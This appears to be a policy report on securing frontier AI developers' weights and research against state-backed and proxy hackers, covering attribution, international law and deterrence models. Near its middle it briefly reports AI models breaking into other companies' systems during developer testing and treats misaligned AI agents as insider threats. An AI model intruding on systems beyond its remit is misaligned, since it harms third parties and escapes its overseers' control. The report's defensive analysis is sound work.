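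This is right for a developer that has reached SL5, as long as the partners bring nothing that a single leading state would lack. With OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3, no frontier developer is close to that level. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed about whether SL5 was achievable. Some believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone.

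Until a developer reaches SL5, the risk of joint or proxy attacks affects which defences it should build first. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next. A developer worried about proxies has good reason to make an exception for hardware-enforced output limits, which belong to SL4 but also work against criminals who have a state's help. It might also start screening job candidates for false identities earlier, since a planted employee could help a criminal gang get in.

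*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends research on devices that would protect weights in hardware and give attackers far fewer points to attack. The devices would help against attackers working alone or together, provided they could not break them. They could also make SL5 less disruptive, but developers cannot rely on them for this year's defences.

Two states working together can also use legal authority in both countries, which neither could do alone. If a developer keeps weights in a data centre abroad, the government there may be able to order the staff to give access to them. A foreign intelligence service with that government's help would not need to break in. Even a developer that had prepared for OC5 should therefore consider which governments could compel its hosts, and whom those governments might help.

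SL5 for weights can still leave a developer's other assets exposed. The standard proposed by Thiergart and colleagues goes beyond RAND's focus on theft to cover the integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets. It is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its AI research, where the models may be worth more for internal research than for sale. A saboteur there might do as much damage as a thief.

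### Algorithmic insights

Limits on outgoing data are much less useful for protecting algorithmic insights, because an employee can give one away in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors for insights. Six of these were new, including approaching former employees, drawing information out of people in conversation, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

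Stealing an insight may also take fewer stages. Suppose a group needs only to enter the network and spread through it to find a document describing a new training method. With the figures from the earlier example, Group A would succeed 36 per cent of the time and Group B 12 per cent. Together they would still succeed only 36 per cent of the time, because Group A is at least as good as Group B at both stages. If they tried separately, at least one would succeed 44 per cent of the time. Groups that want such an insight therefore have less reason to cooperate, and the developer should expect more of them to try on their own.

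Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central defence. The developer divides its knowledge so that few people know all of it, and restricts who can see each part. This lowers the risk from any one insider, but it also gives attackers a new reason to cooperate. Suppose a developer splits a method among three teams, and an intelligence service has a 30 per cent chance of recruiting someone in each. Its chance of getting all three parts is 0.3^3, or 2.7 per cent. If a second service has the same chances and the two share what they learn, they have a 51 per cent chance of recruiting someone in any given team and a 13 per cent chance of getting the whole method. These figures are also illustrative and assume that recruitments are independent of one another.

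Compartments are still worth having, since 13 per cent is far better than losing the method to the first person who talks. But developers should not assume that a stolen fragment is harmless. A good engineer may be able to work out the rest of a method from one part, while part of a model's weights is usually worth much less than the whole. A service could also learn the idea from a conversation at a conference and get the code from someone else.

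The strictest levels would change how researchers live and work, with isolated rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights only at level two. This makes sense if the developer thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Against a state with capable AI companies of its own, the insights may need the stronger protection, because those companies could use a stolen method in every later model.

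Internal AI tools can also weaken the compartments between teams. A coding assistant that can search the company's entire codebase may show one team's work to another. The developer should limit the assistant to what the employee using it is allowed to access. Otherwise an attacker who recruits one person or takes over one account may get everything the assistant can find.

### AI tools in place of partners

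A group that lacked skilled people once had to hire them, find a partner or do without. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It reported that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each run sustained campaigns against multiple victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one of the criminal operations, AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic sees only how people use its own models, and it chose notable cases over typical ones, so its report does not show how common such campaigns are.

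In the four-stage example, suppose that AI raises Group A's chances of reaching the weights and of removing them to 0.4 each. If Group A acts alone, its overall chance of success rises from 0.7 to 5.8 per cent. Working with Group B would still raise that to 9 per cent, but Group A would do better alone if the risk of betrayal were above 36 per cent. Without AI, that threshold was 92 per cent.

The developer would be barely safer if the partnership then broke up. If the partners attacked separately, the chance that at least one would succeed is 8.6 per cent, almost as high as when they worked together. A fall in the number of proxy operations could therefore mean only that more groups had learned to carry out the whole operation themselves.

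AI can replace partners' labour more easily than the other things they provide. It cannot give a group legal authority over a data centre or the trust of a long-serving employee. Rare exploits also remain valuable. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it, but the group still used DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits that had already spread among several other groups.

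AI may even increase the trade in access to networks. One criminal in Anthropic's report ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Anthropic also noted that criminals who find ways into networks later resell that access. If AI lets them find more ways in, states will have more to buy. Developers can therefore expect states to need contractors less for routine work but to be at least as interested in buying access.

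An AI agent inside the developer could also replace a human insider. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as insider threats and expect defences against states to cover much of the risk. However, the current version of their standard contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. A developer can start by applying its existing rules for employees to its agents. An agent should need a second approval before it can access the weights, and the data it sends out should count towards the same total limit as everyone else's.

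## Working out who was responsible

A developer can limit the data that leaves its network without knowing who might steal it. A government that wants to respond to a theft has to establish who was behind it. This is attribution, and it involves three questions:

- Which machines and tools did the intruders use?
- Which people used them?
- Which state, if any, is responsible for what those people did?

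Investigators may be able to answer only one of these questions. SWP points out that in the Yahoo case, Aleksey Belan's notoriety as a criminal gave the FSB officers deep cover.

### Evidence about machines, people and states

| Question | Useful evidence | How attackers mislead investigators | What a proxy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines and tools? | Malware, server addresses, login records | They use relay networks, copy another group's code or alter timestamps | The tools may really belong to criminals |
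| Which people? | Reused usernames, working hours, language, payments, mistakes | They work odd hours or plant foreign words | The hackers are outsiders with lives and businesses of their own |
| Which state? | Intercepted orders, contracts, informants, choice of target | They give orders in person and pay through intermediaries | Identifying the hackers no longer identifies the state |

Investigators usually become less certain as they move from technical questions to political ones. Rid and Buchanan explain in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that log files and malware can show exactly how intruders got in, but analysts have to develop and test hypotheses to work out the motive.

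Attackers reuse servers and code to save effort, which lets investigators link one operation to another. The link is stronger when the code is rare. Stuxnet and a later spying tool, Duqu, shared important modules that were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both, though the shared code did not show who those people were.

Working hours are a common clue to who the hackers are. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' malware checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai. The operators switched it off for lunch. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake, as are language clues like the Spanish slang that Kaspersky found in a spying tool called Careto. Mistakes can be more revealing. The FBI was watching when one leader of the hacking collective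 Anonymous forgot, just once, to turn on the software that hid his internet address.

Investigators can sometimes link an attack to a state by identifying a person involved. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, started with a username, "cpyy", that had turned up in several break-ins. Registration records linked it to someone called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". The pictures showed military hats and a building that Hartley located in Shanghai. It was the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the People's Liberation Army. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, though they report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into hackers' online identities.

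The method worked because Chen's apparent employer was part of the state. If the photographs had shown a private contractor's office, Hartley would have needed a contract, a payment or a message to learn who had ordered the break-ins. According to *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026), the company behind QTFY, the Chinese group that broke into American national laboratories, had both the Ministry of State Security and the army as clients. Even a complete list of its staff would not show which client had wanted a particular break-in, or whether any client had. Both clients belonged to the same state, so that state was responsible if either ordered a break-in. If a contractor sold to two governments, investigators could identify every hacker and still not know which state was responsible.

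AI agents can work at any hour and write in any language, which can remove some of the clues investigators use to identify the people behind an attack. In July 2026, up to eight agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security company Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. If attackers use a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have records of their requests, but Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no such records with anyone else.

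In *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, Huo (2026) reported that AI models broke into other companies' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. These break-ins add another kind of suspect, an AI system that may be acting for neither a criminal nor a state.

### The false flag at the 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down the stadium's Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. The malware, which researchers called Olympic Destroyer, was hard to attribute because different parts of it resembled Russia's NotPetya, the tools of Chinese groups, and the work of North Korea's Lazarus group.

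In March 2018 Kaspersky showed that the clearest link between Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus was forged. The link was in the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming software leaves inside a finished program and that lists the tools used to build it. The header in one component of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the header in earlier Lazarus malware because somebody had copied it. Kaspersky could tell because the header listed a 1990s version of Microsoft's software, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then.

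This explained the North Korean clue but didn't identify the attackers. Andy Greenberg described in *Wired* in 2019 how Michael Matonis, a researcher at FireEye, ignored the malware's code and instead studied the booby-trapped documents that the hackers had emailed to Olympic organisations before the attack. He traced the servers behind those documents to a web domain that hackers had used against American state election authorities in 2016, in an operation that American officials attributed to the GRU.

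American intelligence officials told *The Washington Post* in February 2018 that the GRU was responsible for the Olympic attack. The formal public case came 32 months later, in October 2020, when the United States charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, also known as Sandworm, and Britain publicly blamed the same unit.

The hackers had forged evidence about how they built the malware but had failed to separate the operation from their older servers. A false flag has to be consistent with everything else investigators can find, including evidence the attackers have forgotten about. A state that hires criminals has an easier job because the people, tools and servers are all real, so there may be no forgery to expose. Turla gained a similar advantage by taking over an Iranian group's systems, because the Iranian servers were real.

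### How often attribution succeeds

Several scholars think that investigators can usually identify an attacker if they have enough time and intelligence. Rid and Buchanan argue that "attribution is what states make of it", rather than a problem that is either solvable or unsolvable. Their best example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions at the Pentagon, NASA and American universities that came to light in 1998. The evidence on the computers at first overwhelmed the FBI. The Defense Department then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images, which could show whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment at suspected buildings. With all this evidence, investigators could blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

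Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* that attribution also depends on the target's value. An attack on something valuable and well protected takes more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and the victim has more reason to pay for a long investigation. So the many small attacks that nobody solves are a poor guide to what would happen after a large one. Egloff adds in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity has been attributed, contrary to conventional wisdom.

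If this is right, the theft of a frontier model should be easier to attribute than an ordinary break-in, because the attackers would have to do more and several governments would want to know who did it. But someone has to notice the theft first. Rid and Buchanan observe that companies and agencies base how much they investigate on the damage they can see, and may ignore an intrusion that seems to have done none. Since stealing weights leaves no files missing, a developer that found a minor criminal infection could easily end the investigation before anyone considered whether a state was involved.

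Some doubt that investigators can untangle mixed operations. SWP describes how Russian services use unfamiliar groups to misdirect investigators, and a known Chinese contractor may carry out an intrusion without a state customer. Governments sometimes have better evidence than they can publish, because disclosing it would expose an informant or an intercepted channel.

Dividing an operation between groups makes attribution harder. In 2011 hackers broke into RSA, a company that made login tokens, and reportedly used what they stole to break into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Investigators connected the two intrusions. If one group had stolen the data and sold it to another, investigators might have identified who carried out both break-ins and still not known who had commissioned the first.

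Optimists about attribution have been right more often than pessimists about whether investigators can identify the machines and people behind an attack. Their evidence that investigators can identify the responsible state is weaker than it looks, because most of their examples are attacks by a state's own officers, and all of them are cases that somebody solved. Egloff's judgement likewise covers only activity that came to light. If a proxy stole from an AI developer, investigators would probably identify the tools within weeks and some of the people within months or years. Identifying whoever commissioned the theft would depend largely on luck, such as a leak or an arrest abroad.

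### A Bayesian example

For an analyst, leaving out the correct explanation is a worse mistake than running out of evidence. Suppose an AI developer discovers an intrusion. Before examining the malware, an analyst assigns a probability of 0.5 to a state acting alone, 0.3 to criminals acting alone and 0.2 to a state using criminals (all figures in this example are invented). The analyst then finds a tool that criminals commonly use, and estimates that the chance of finding it was 0.1 if a state acted alone and 0.9 under either of the other explanations.

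Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the chance of finding the tool, then divide by the total.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of finding the tool | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Criminals alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 54% |
| State using criminals | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 36% |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.50** | **100%** |

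The probability that a state was involved falls from 70 to 46 per cent. An analyst who did not consider that a state might use criminals would compare only the first two rows and get 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.27), or 16 per cent. That analyst would probably close the case as ordinary crime.

Finding more criminal tools would widen the gap between the two analysts' estimates. Such tools are equally likely whether the criminals worked for themselves or for a state, so finding them does not change the ratio of 0.3 to 0.2 between those explanations. The first analyst's probability of state involvement therefore never drops below 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40 per cent, while the second analyst's approaches zero as more tools are found.

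The first analyst should therefore look for evidence that would distinguish a gang working for a state from one working for itself. Suppose the intruders ignored the developer's payment data and searched for model weights. If the chance of this is 0.8 when a state is involved and 0.2 when criminals act alone, the first analyst's estimate of state involvement rises from 46 to 77 per cent. The same evidence raises the second analyst's estimate to only 43 per cent.

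A state acting alone might use a criminal tool as a false flag or because it is cheap. If it would do so 30 per cent of the time, finding such a tool lowers the probability of state involvement only to 55 per cent. An attacker's reputation for deception therefore makes clues less informative.

The starting probabilities are harder to choose. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes working out which states have the capacity and incentive to delegate attacks to outsiders before looking at the attack. This should reduce false accusations, which can lead to circular reasoning and growing hostility. But an analyst who has already raised China's starting probability because China wants AI models should not count that motive again when the intruders turn out to want AI models.

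Prejudice can also distort attribution. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders, even without evidence of any contact. An American investigator who finds a Chinese contractor in an AI developer's network could likewise assume that the Chinese government was responsible. Suspicion of one state also shifts attention away from others, and *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models mathematically how this affects deterrence.

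### When a state is legally responsible

A government may be convinced that another state was behind a theft and still be unable to hold that state legally responsible. To do so, it has to show that the theft counts as an act of that state and breached an international obligation. The usual guide to the first requirement is the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

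A state is always responsible for its own organs, including its intelligence services. A front company might count as an organ too, but only if it depends completely on the state and has no real freedom to make decisions. Four other articles matter for proxied and joint operations:

- **Article 8** makes a state responsible for people who act on its instructions, or under its direction or control.
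- **Article 11** makes it responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards.
- **Article 16** makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state to commit a wrongful act, if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper done it.
- **Article 47** lets a victim hold each state to account when several are responsible for the same wrongful act.

Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have under Article 8. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them and had helped choose targets. The court ruled that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible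 for its own acts, including arming and training the rebels.

In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control" of an organised armed group, to decide in the case of Duško Tadić whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict. The state had to help plan or coordinate the group's military activity, not just pay for it, but did not have to direct each operation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected this test for holding states responsible and kept the effective control test, so a government preparing a case today should plan to meet the stricter standard.

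Some lawyers want a lower threshold for holding states responsible for hacking by proxies. Hakmeh and colleagues explain that the existing tests date from a time when proxies generally needed a state to supply their weapons, whereas hackers can buy what they need cheaply. They expect any change to take years, because states that benefit from the present rules have no reason to give them up.

### A purchased foothold, a tasked gang and a tolerated one

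Suppose a criminal breaks into an AI developer and sells the access to an intelligence service. When the service's officers log in, their conduct is an act of the state, whether or not the state controlled the criminal. The original break-in is different because the state gave no instructions for it. Article 11 might apply if the state adopted the break-in as its own, as Iran did in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, but a secret buyer is very unlikely to do that. The victim's government therefore needs to prove who used the access after the sale, and proof of the sale alone would help only a little.

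If the service instead tasks a gang with stealing a named developer's weights, Article 8 should cover the theft. A specific instruction is enough, even if the gang is otherwise independent. A list of interesting companies and a promise of payment might not be, because suggesting targets or giving money does not by itself amount to effective control. If the gang also encrypts the developer's files and demands a ransom for itself, the state's responsibility for the theft would not by itself make it responsible for the extortion. Investigators who recover the gang's messages should check closely whether the service ordered the theft or only hinted at it, because that could decide the case.

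If the state only tolerates the gang or encourages it from a distance, the gang's thefts are not acts of the state under Article 8. Praising the thefts afterwards would rarely amount to adopting them under Article 11. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that patriotic hackers might theoretically have interfered in American elections. Hakmeh and colleagues think such remarks would probably not have met the conditions of Article 11 unless he had clearly endorsed the hackers' acts as part of a Russian state effort.

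A legal case requires showing which rule was broken as well as who broke it. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, and states disagree about whether an intrusion that causes no damage violates another state's sovereignty. A government could therefore prove that a foreign service copied a private company's weights and still struggle to identify a rule that the copying broke. It would have a stronger case against sabotage of a training run, which does damage on the victim's territory. Hakmeh and colleagues report that no state has explicitly tied a public accusation of hacking to a violation of international law.

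### When two states take part

Suppose the FSB knowingly gave North Korean hackers a way into a developer's network so that they could destroy a training run. North Korea would be responsible for the sabotage. Russia would be responsible for its help under Article 16 if it knew what the North Koreans intended and if the sabotage was unlawful for both states. If the North Koreans had stolen the access without Russia's knowledge, Russia would not have aided them. Article 16 covers only help from one state to another, so it does not apply to a state that supplies a criminal gang.

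If officers from both countries carried out the sabotage together, the victim's government could pursue either state or both under Article 47, but could not recover more than its total loss. The article does not relax the standard of proof. A government that knew one of two states was responsible, but could not tell which, would have no case under Article 47 against either.

### The duty to stop attackers at home

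A state that tolerates a gang on its territory may still face legal consequences. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this the duty of due diligence.

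In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a similar norm for cyberspace and said states should try to prevent non-state actors on their territory from committing such acts. States still disagree about whether the duty is binding. According to Hakmeh and colleagues, most states that have published a position say it is, as do the EU and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law.

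States also disagree about what the duty requires. Even its supporters disagree about whether it applies only when a government knows about an attack or also when it should have known, and whether the government must prevent attacks or only act to stop them. The duty is to make reasonable efforts, so a successful attack does not in itself show a breach. A poor country with few investigators could meet the duty by doing much less than Russia or China would have to do.

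The dispute is awkward for the countries with the most to lose from AI theft. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, denies that due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace, so it would find it hard to accuse Russia of breaking that rule by sheltering a gang that had stolen from either company. American agencies think Beijing probably knew about the distillation campaigns. Such knowledge can trigger the duty of due diligence, but the United States would also have to show that the campaigns violated its rights as a state, and not just the companies' terms of use.

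### What governments can do without full proof

Full legal attribution matters most when a victim wants to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop a violation. They must be proportionate and cannot involve force. France and Switzerland have said that a breach of due diligence can also justify them, in which case the victim would not have to prove that the state controlled the hackers. Hakmeh and colleagues discuss several responses that require less attribution and that governments have used or could use against proxies.

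| Response | What the government has to establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecute a hacker | That this person committed the crime, whoever gave the orders | The suspect may stay in a country that refuses extradition |
| Sanction people and companies | The grounds set out in the government's own sanctions law | Many targets have few assets abroad |
| Seize servers and domains | That hackers are using them | Groups rebuild or move elsewhere |
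| Expel diplomats or protest publicly | Nothing in law, since these acts are lawful anyway | The other state may accept the cost or retaliate |
| Plead necessity | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, and no other way to protect it | The conditions are very strict |

Criminal charges suit attacks carried out through proxies especially well because a court can convict the hacker without deciding whether a state was behind the attack. Prosecutions can also produce evidence of any state involvement, from seized phones and defendants who cooperate. Police can arrest suspects who travel abroad, as South Korea and Italy did with Russians linked to the Phobos ransomware. The United States also secured the extradition of a Ukrainian woman accused of helping two Russian-backed hacktivist groups.

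Seizing infrastructure is quicker and does not depend on an arrest. SWP reports that Operation Endgame, the Western campaign against ransomware suppliers, took down 300 servers and 650 domains in one phase. SWP wants governments to develop more responses like this, which do not require a political judgement about who was responsible. After a theft of model weights, however, taking the thieves' servers offline would help only if the police acted before anyone made another copy.

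A government could invoke necessity to justify acting against hackers abroad without attributing their actions to any state. Several European countries, the EU and Japan accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations. A government might invoke it to interrupt the sabotage of a system that essential services depend on. Invoking it after a theft of model weights would be much harder, because the loss would already have happened and an operation abroad could not undo it.

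Most of these measures need evidence that private companies hold. Hakmeh and colleagues note that local law or terms of service may prevent a provider from handing over data, and that formal requests between governments are slow. An AI developer can avoid part of the problem by specifying in its contracts what its cloud hosts and suppliers must preserve and disclose after an intrusion. It should also keep its own login and data-transfer records for several years. In the Olympic case, charges came almost three years after the attack. A developer that deletes its records after 90 days may by then have nothing left to compare with data from a suspect's phone.

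## Deterrence when several states are under suspicion

Investigators who cannot prove which state was behind a theft can often still narrow it down to a few. Deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging attacks by threatening to retaliate, then depends on how the victim's government responds to those suspects. If it usually punishes the most likely suspect, the other states can attack at less risk.

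Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modeled this problem mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). They found that states can become more aggressive together without any contact between them.

### The model

There are *n* possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who carried it out. It can punish one or more of the attackers, or none.

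The signal can mislead the defender in three ways:

- **False alarm.** The defender sees an attack that did not happen. In 2018 America's Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to enter its voter database. The "hackers" were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch.
- **Missed attack.** The defender does not notice a real attack. While Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage.
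- **Misidentification.** The defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for break-ins at military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

After a signal *s*, the defender's belief that attacker *i* is guilty follows from Bayes' rule:

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / [ n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)) ]

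| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| βᵢ(s) | Probability that *i* attacked, given signal *s* |
| γ | Probability that one of the attackers gets an opportunity |
| n | Number of possible attackers |
| pᵢ | Probability that *i* attacks when it has an opportunity |
| πᵢ(s) | Probability of signal *s* if *i* attacked |
| π₀(s) | Probability of signal *s* if nobody attacked |
| Σⱼ | Sum over all possible attackers, including *i* |

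The top of the fraction is the probability that *i* would attack and produce this signal. The bottom adds up the probabilities of all the ways the signal could arise, including a false alarm.

Punishing a guilty attacker brings the defender a benefit, yᵢ, for example by interrupting the attack or building a reputation for hitting back. Punishing an innocent one brings the same benefit but also a cost, which the model sets at 1. The defender therefore punishes *i* only if

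yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ(s),

that is, if the benefit exceeds the probability that *i* is innocent. Each attacker, in turn, attacks only if its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its own chance of punishment. The model also sets an attacker's cost of punishment at 1, so gains and risks are in the same units.

### How one state's attacks shelter another

Suppose someone steals an AI developer's weights, and the evidence fits two states, A and B, equally well. There are no false alarms. The formula then reduces to

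β_B = p_B / (p_A + p_B).

In an example with invented figures, states A and B each attack at 20 per cent of their opportunities, so suspicion of each is 50 per cent, and the government will punish B only if the benefit exceeds 0.5. If only A's rate then rises to 60 per cent, suspicion of B falls to 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent, and the benefit needed to justify punishing B rises to 0.75. B can now expect more of its attacks to go unpunished, so it attacks more.

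How much more B attacks depends on further assumptions. Suppose the government's benefit from punishing B is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that it punishes B after an attack then equals its suspicion of B. Suppose also that 60 per cent of B's opportunities are worth nothing to B, and the rest are equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. If A stays at 60 per cent, B's rate rises from 20 to about 27 per cent. At that rate, suspicion of B has climbed back to 31 per cent, and B no longer gains by attacking more often. Suspicion of A has fallen from 75 to 69 per cent, which gives A a reason to attack even more.

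Before B reacts, its total risk of punishment is unchanged, because there are twice as many attacks and B is half as likely to face punishment after each one. But some of that risk comes from A's attacks, which B cannot prevent. B considers only the risk that its own attack would add, which has halved.

This is tacit coordination. B only needs to know that the government has become more suspicious of A, and it can learn that from a public accusation, without a message from A or access to A's plans. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that if the United States habitually suspects Russia, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia". Timing was already weak evidence of a deal between two states, and tacit coordination makes it weaker.

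The escalation has a limit because suspicion depends on how often the states attack relative to each other. If A and B both doubled their original attack rates, suspicion would again be split equally between them, and neither would be less suspected than before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone). In models of crime waves, by contrast, more crime overstretches the police, so the same city can settle at either a high or a low level of crime.

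States that seem less aggressive can also be more dangerous than their motives suggest. When two states' attacks are equally hard to trace, the more aggressive state faces more suspicion, so it attacks only when it has a lot to gain. The less aggressive state attacks for smaller gains because suspicion falls more on the other. An AI developer that prepared only for China would overlook the danger from these less aggressive states.

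The historical evidence for the sheltering effect is thin. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* cites the GRU's attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which imitated North Korea, and Turla's use of Iranian tools. The Olympic case shows how Russia chose its disguise, but not that it would have attacked less if North Korea's reputation had been better. The Turla case is even weaker evidence because Symantec doubted that Turla had planned a false flag.

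### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it, provided the defender identifies the newly detected attackers at least as well as those it already detected. But a defender that detects more attacks and cannot tell who was behind them can be worse off.

In one example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran punishes a country only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of its guilt:

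1. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran is 76 per cent sure, and when it points to Saudi Arabia, Iran is certain. It punishes both. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent.
2. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi.
3. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now ambiguous, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more.
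4. Because Saudi Arabia attacks more, evidence against Israel becomes less convincing too. Iran is only 67 per cent sure and stops punishing Israel as well.

Both countries end up attacking at every opportunity. Iran would have deterred them better if it had kept failing to detect those attacks. An AI developer should still want to detect such attacks, because it can stop a theft in progress without knowing who the thief is.

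More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is absent, weaker evidence such as a North Korean server looks more like a false alarm, and the United States punishes less often. In the paper's example, North Korea's attack rate rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Investigators who know of a backdoor that only one group uses face the same difficulty when they find an intrusion without it.

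These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A defender cannot make itself worse off by improving its methods in secret. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky advised improving detection and identification at the same time.

### Whom attackers imitate

An attacker in the model prefers to imitate a state that is aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence against such a state is especially convincing because its real attacks usually point to it. The researchers derived this result by letting only one attacker imitate others. If several could, they might all imitate the same state simply because the others did.

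China would be an obvious country to frame for the theft of an American company's weights, because the distillation campaigns have already made it a suspect. That is a reason for caution when the evidence points to China, but it also lets real Chinese hackers claim they were framed.

The model probably makes imitation look too attractive, because in the model a failed imitation points at random to one of the other suspects. In reality, a clumsy forgery can show investigators that somebody wanted to mislead them and prompt them to look more closely, as happened after the Olympics.

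### Whom to threaten

So far we have assumed that the defender decides how to respond after each attack. If it can commit to a response in advance, for example through a military doctrine that commanders must follow, every attacker attacks less. But the best commitment is not to retaliate harder after every attack.

In an example with one attacker, a defender without a commitment punishes half the time after either clear evidence or uninformative evidence, meaning evidence that is equally likely with or without an attack. The attacker uses every opportunity. With the best commitment, the defender punishes 75 per cent of the time after clear evidence and never after uninformative evidence, and the attacker attacks only when it has much to gain. Since there are fewer attacks, a larger share of the uninformative signals are false alarms, so the defender has less reason to act on them.

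In 2010, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. One objection is that an attacker could choose which country took the blame by routing its traffic through hijacked routers there.

The defender should direct its additional threats at the adversary that is easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive one. An adversary is easier to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute or if a slightly higher risk of punishment would change its mind. Suppose A will try to steal a frontier model whatever the penalty, while B is undecided. A stronger threat would have little effect on A but might stop B. On this reasoning, the 2018 American military cyber strategy was wrong to concentrate on Russia and China if it chose them only because they were aggressive.

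Commitment also weakens the sheltering effect, so a rise in A's aggressiveness no longer has to make B more aggressive. When the defender threatens A more and B less, an attack by B does the defender more harm, because the defender is more likely to punish the wrong state in response. Deterring B then becomes more valuable, and the defender may strengthen its threat against B again.

In the model, adding a more damaging punishment to a government's options always improves deterrence. Adding a milder one can weaken it, because the government may impose light sanctions on doubtful evidence when it would otherwise have taken a stronger step. The model leaves out some drawbacks of severe threats, such as the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

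### Threats that attackers have reason to doubt

The defender in the 2020 model can always hurt a guilty attacker. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier model, with one attacker and one victim, that does not include this assumption. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame, and the victim may or may not know whether it is.

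If blame would not hurt the attacker, it should always attack, however good the victim's attribution. If blame would hurt it and the victim knows this, it attacks only when it would gain more than it would lose from being blamed. Better attribution therefore rarely helps the victim. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, for example, the United States had no comparable North Korean target to hit. It named North Korea and imposed largely symbolic sanctions. A government that wants to protect AI developers should check whether it has a penalty that would hurt each suspect before it pays for more certainty about which one is guilty.

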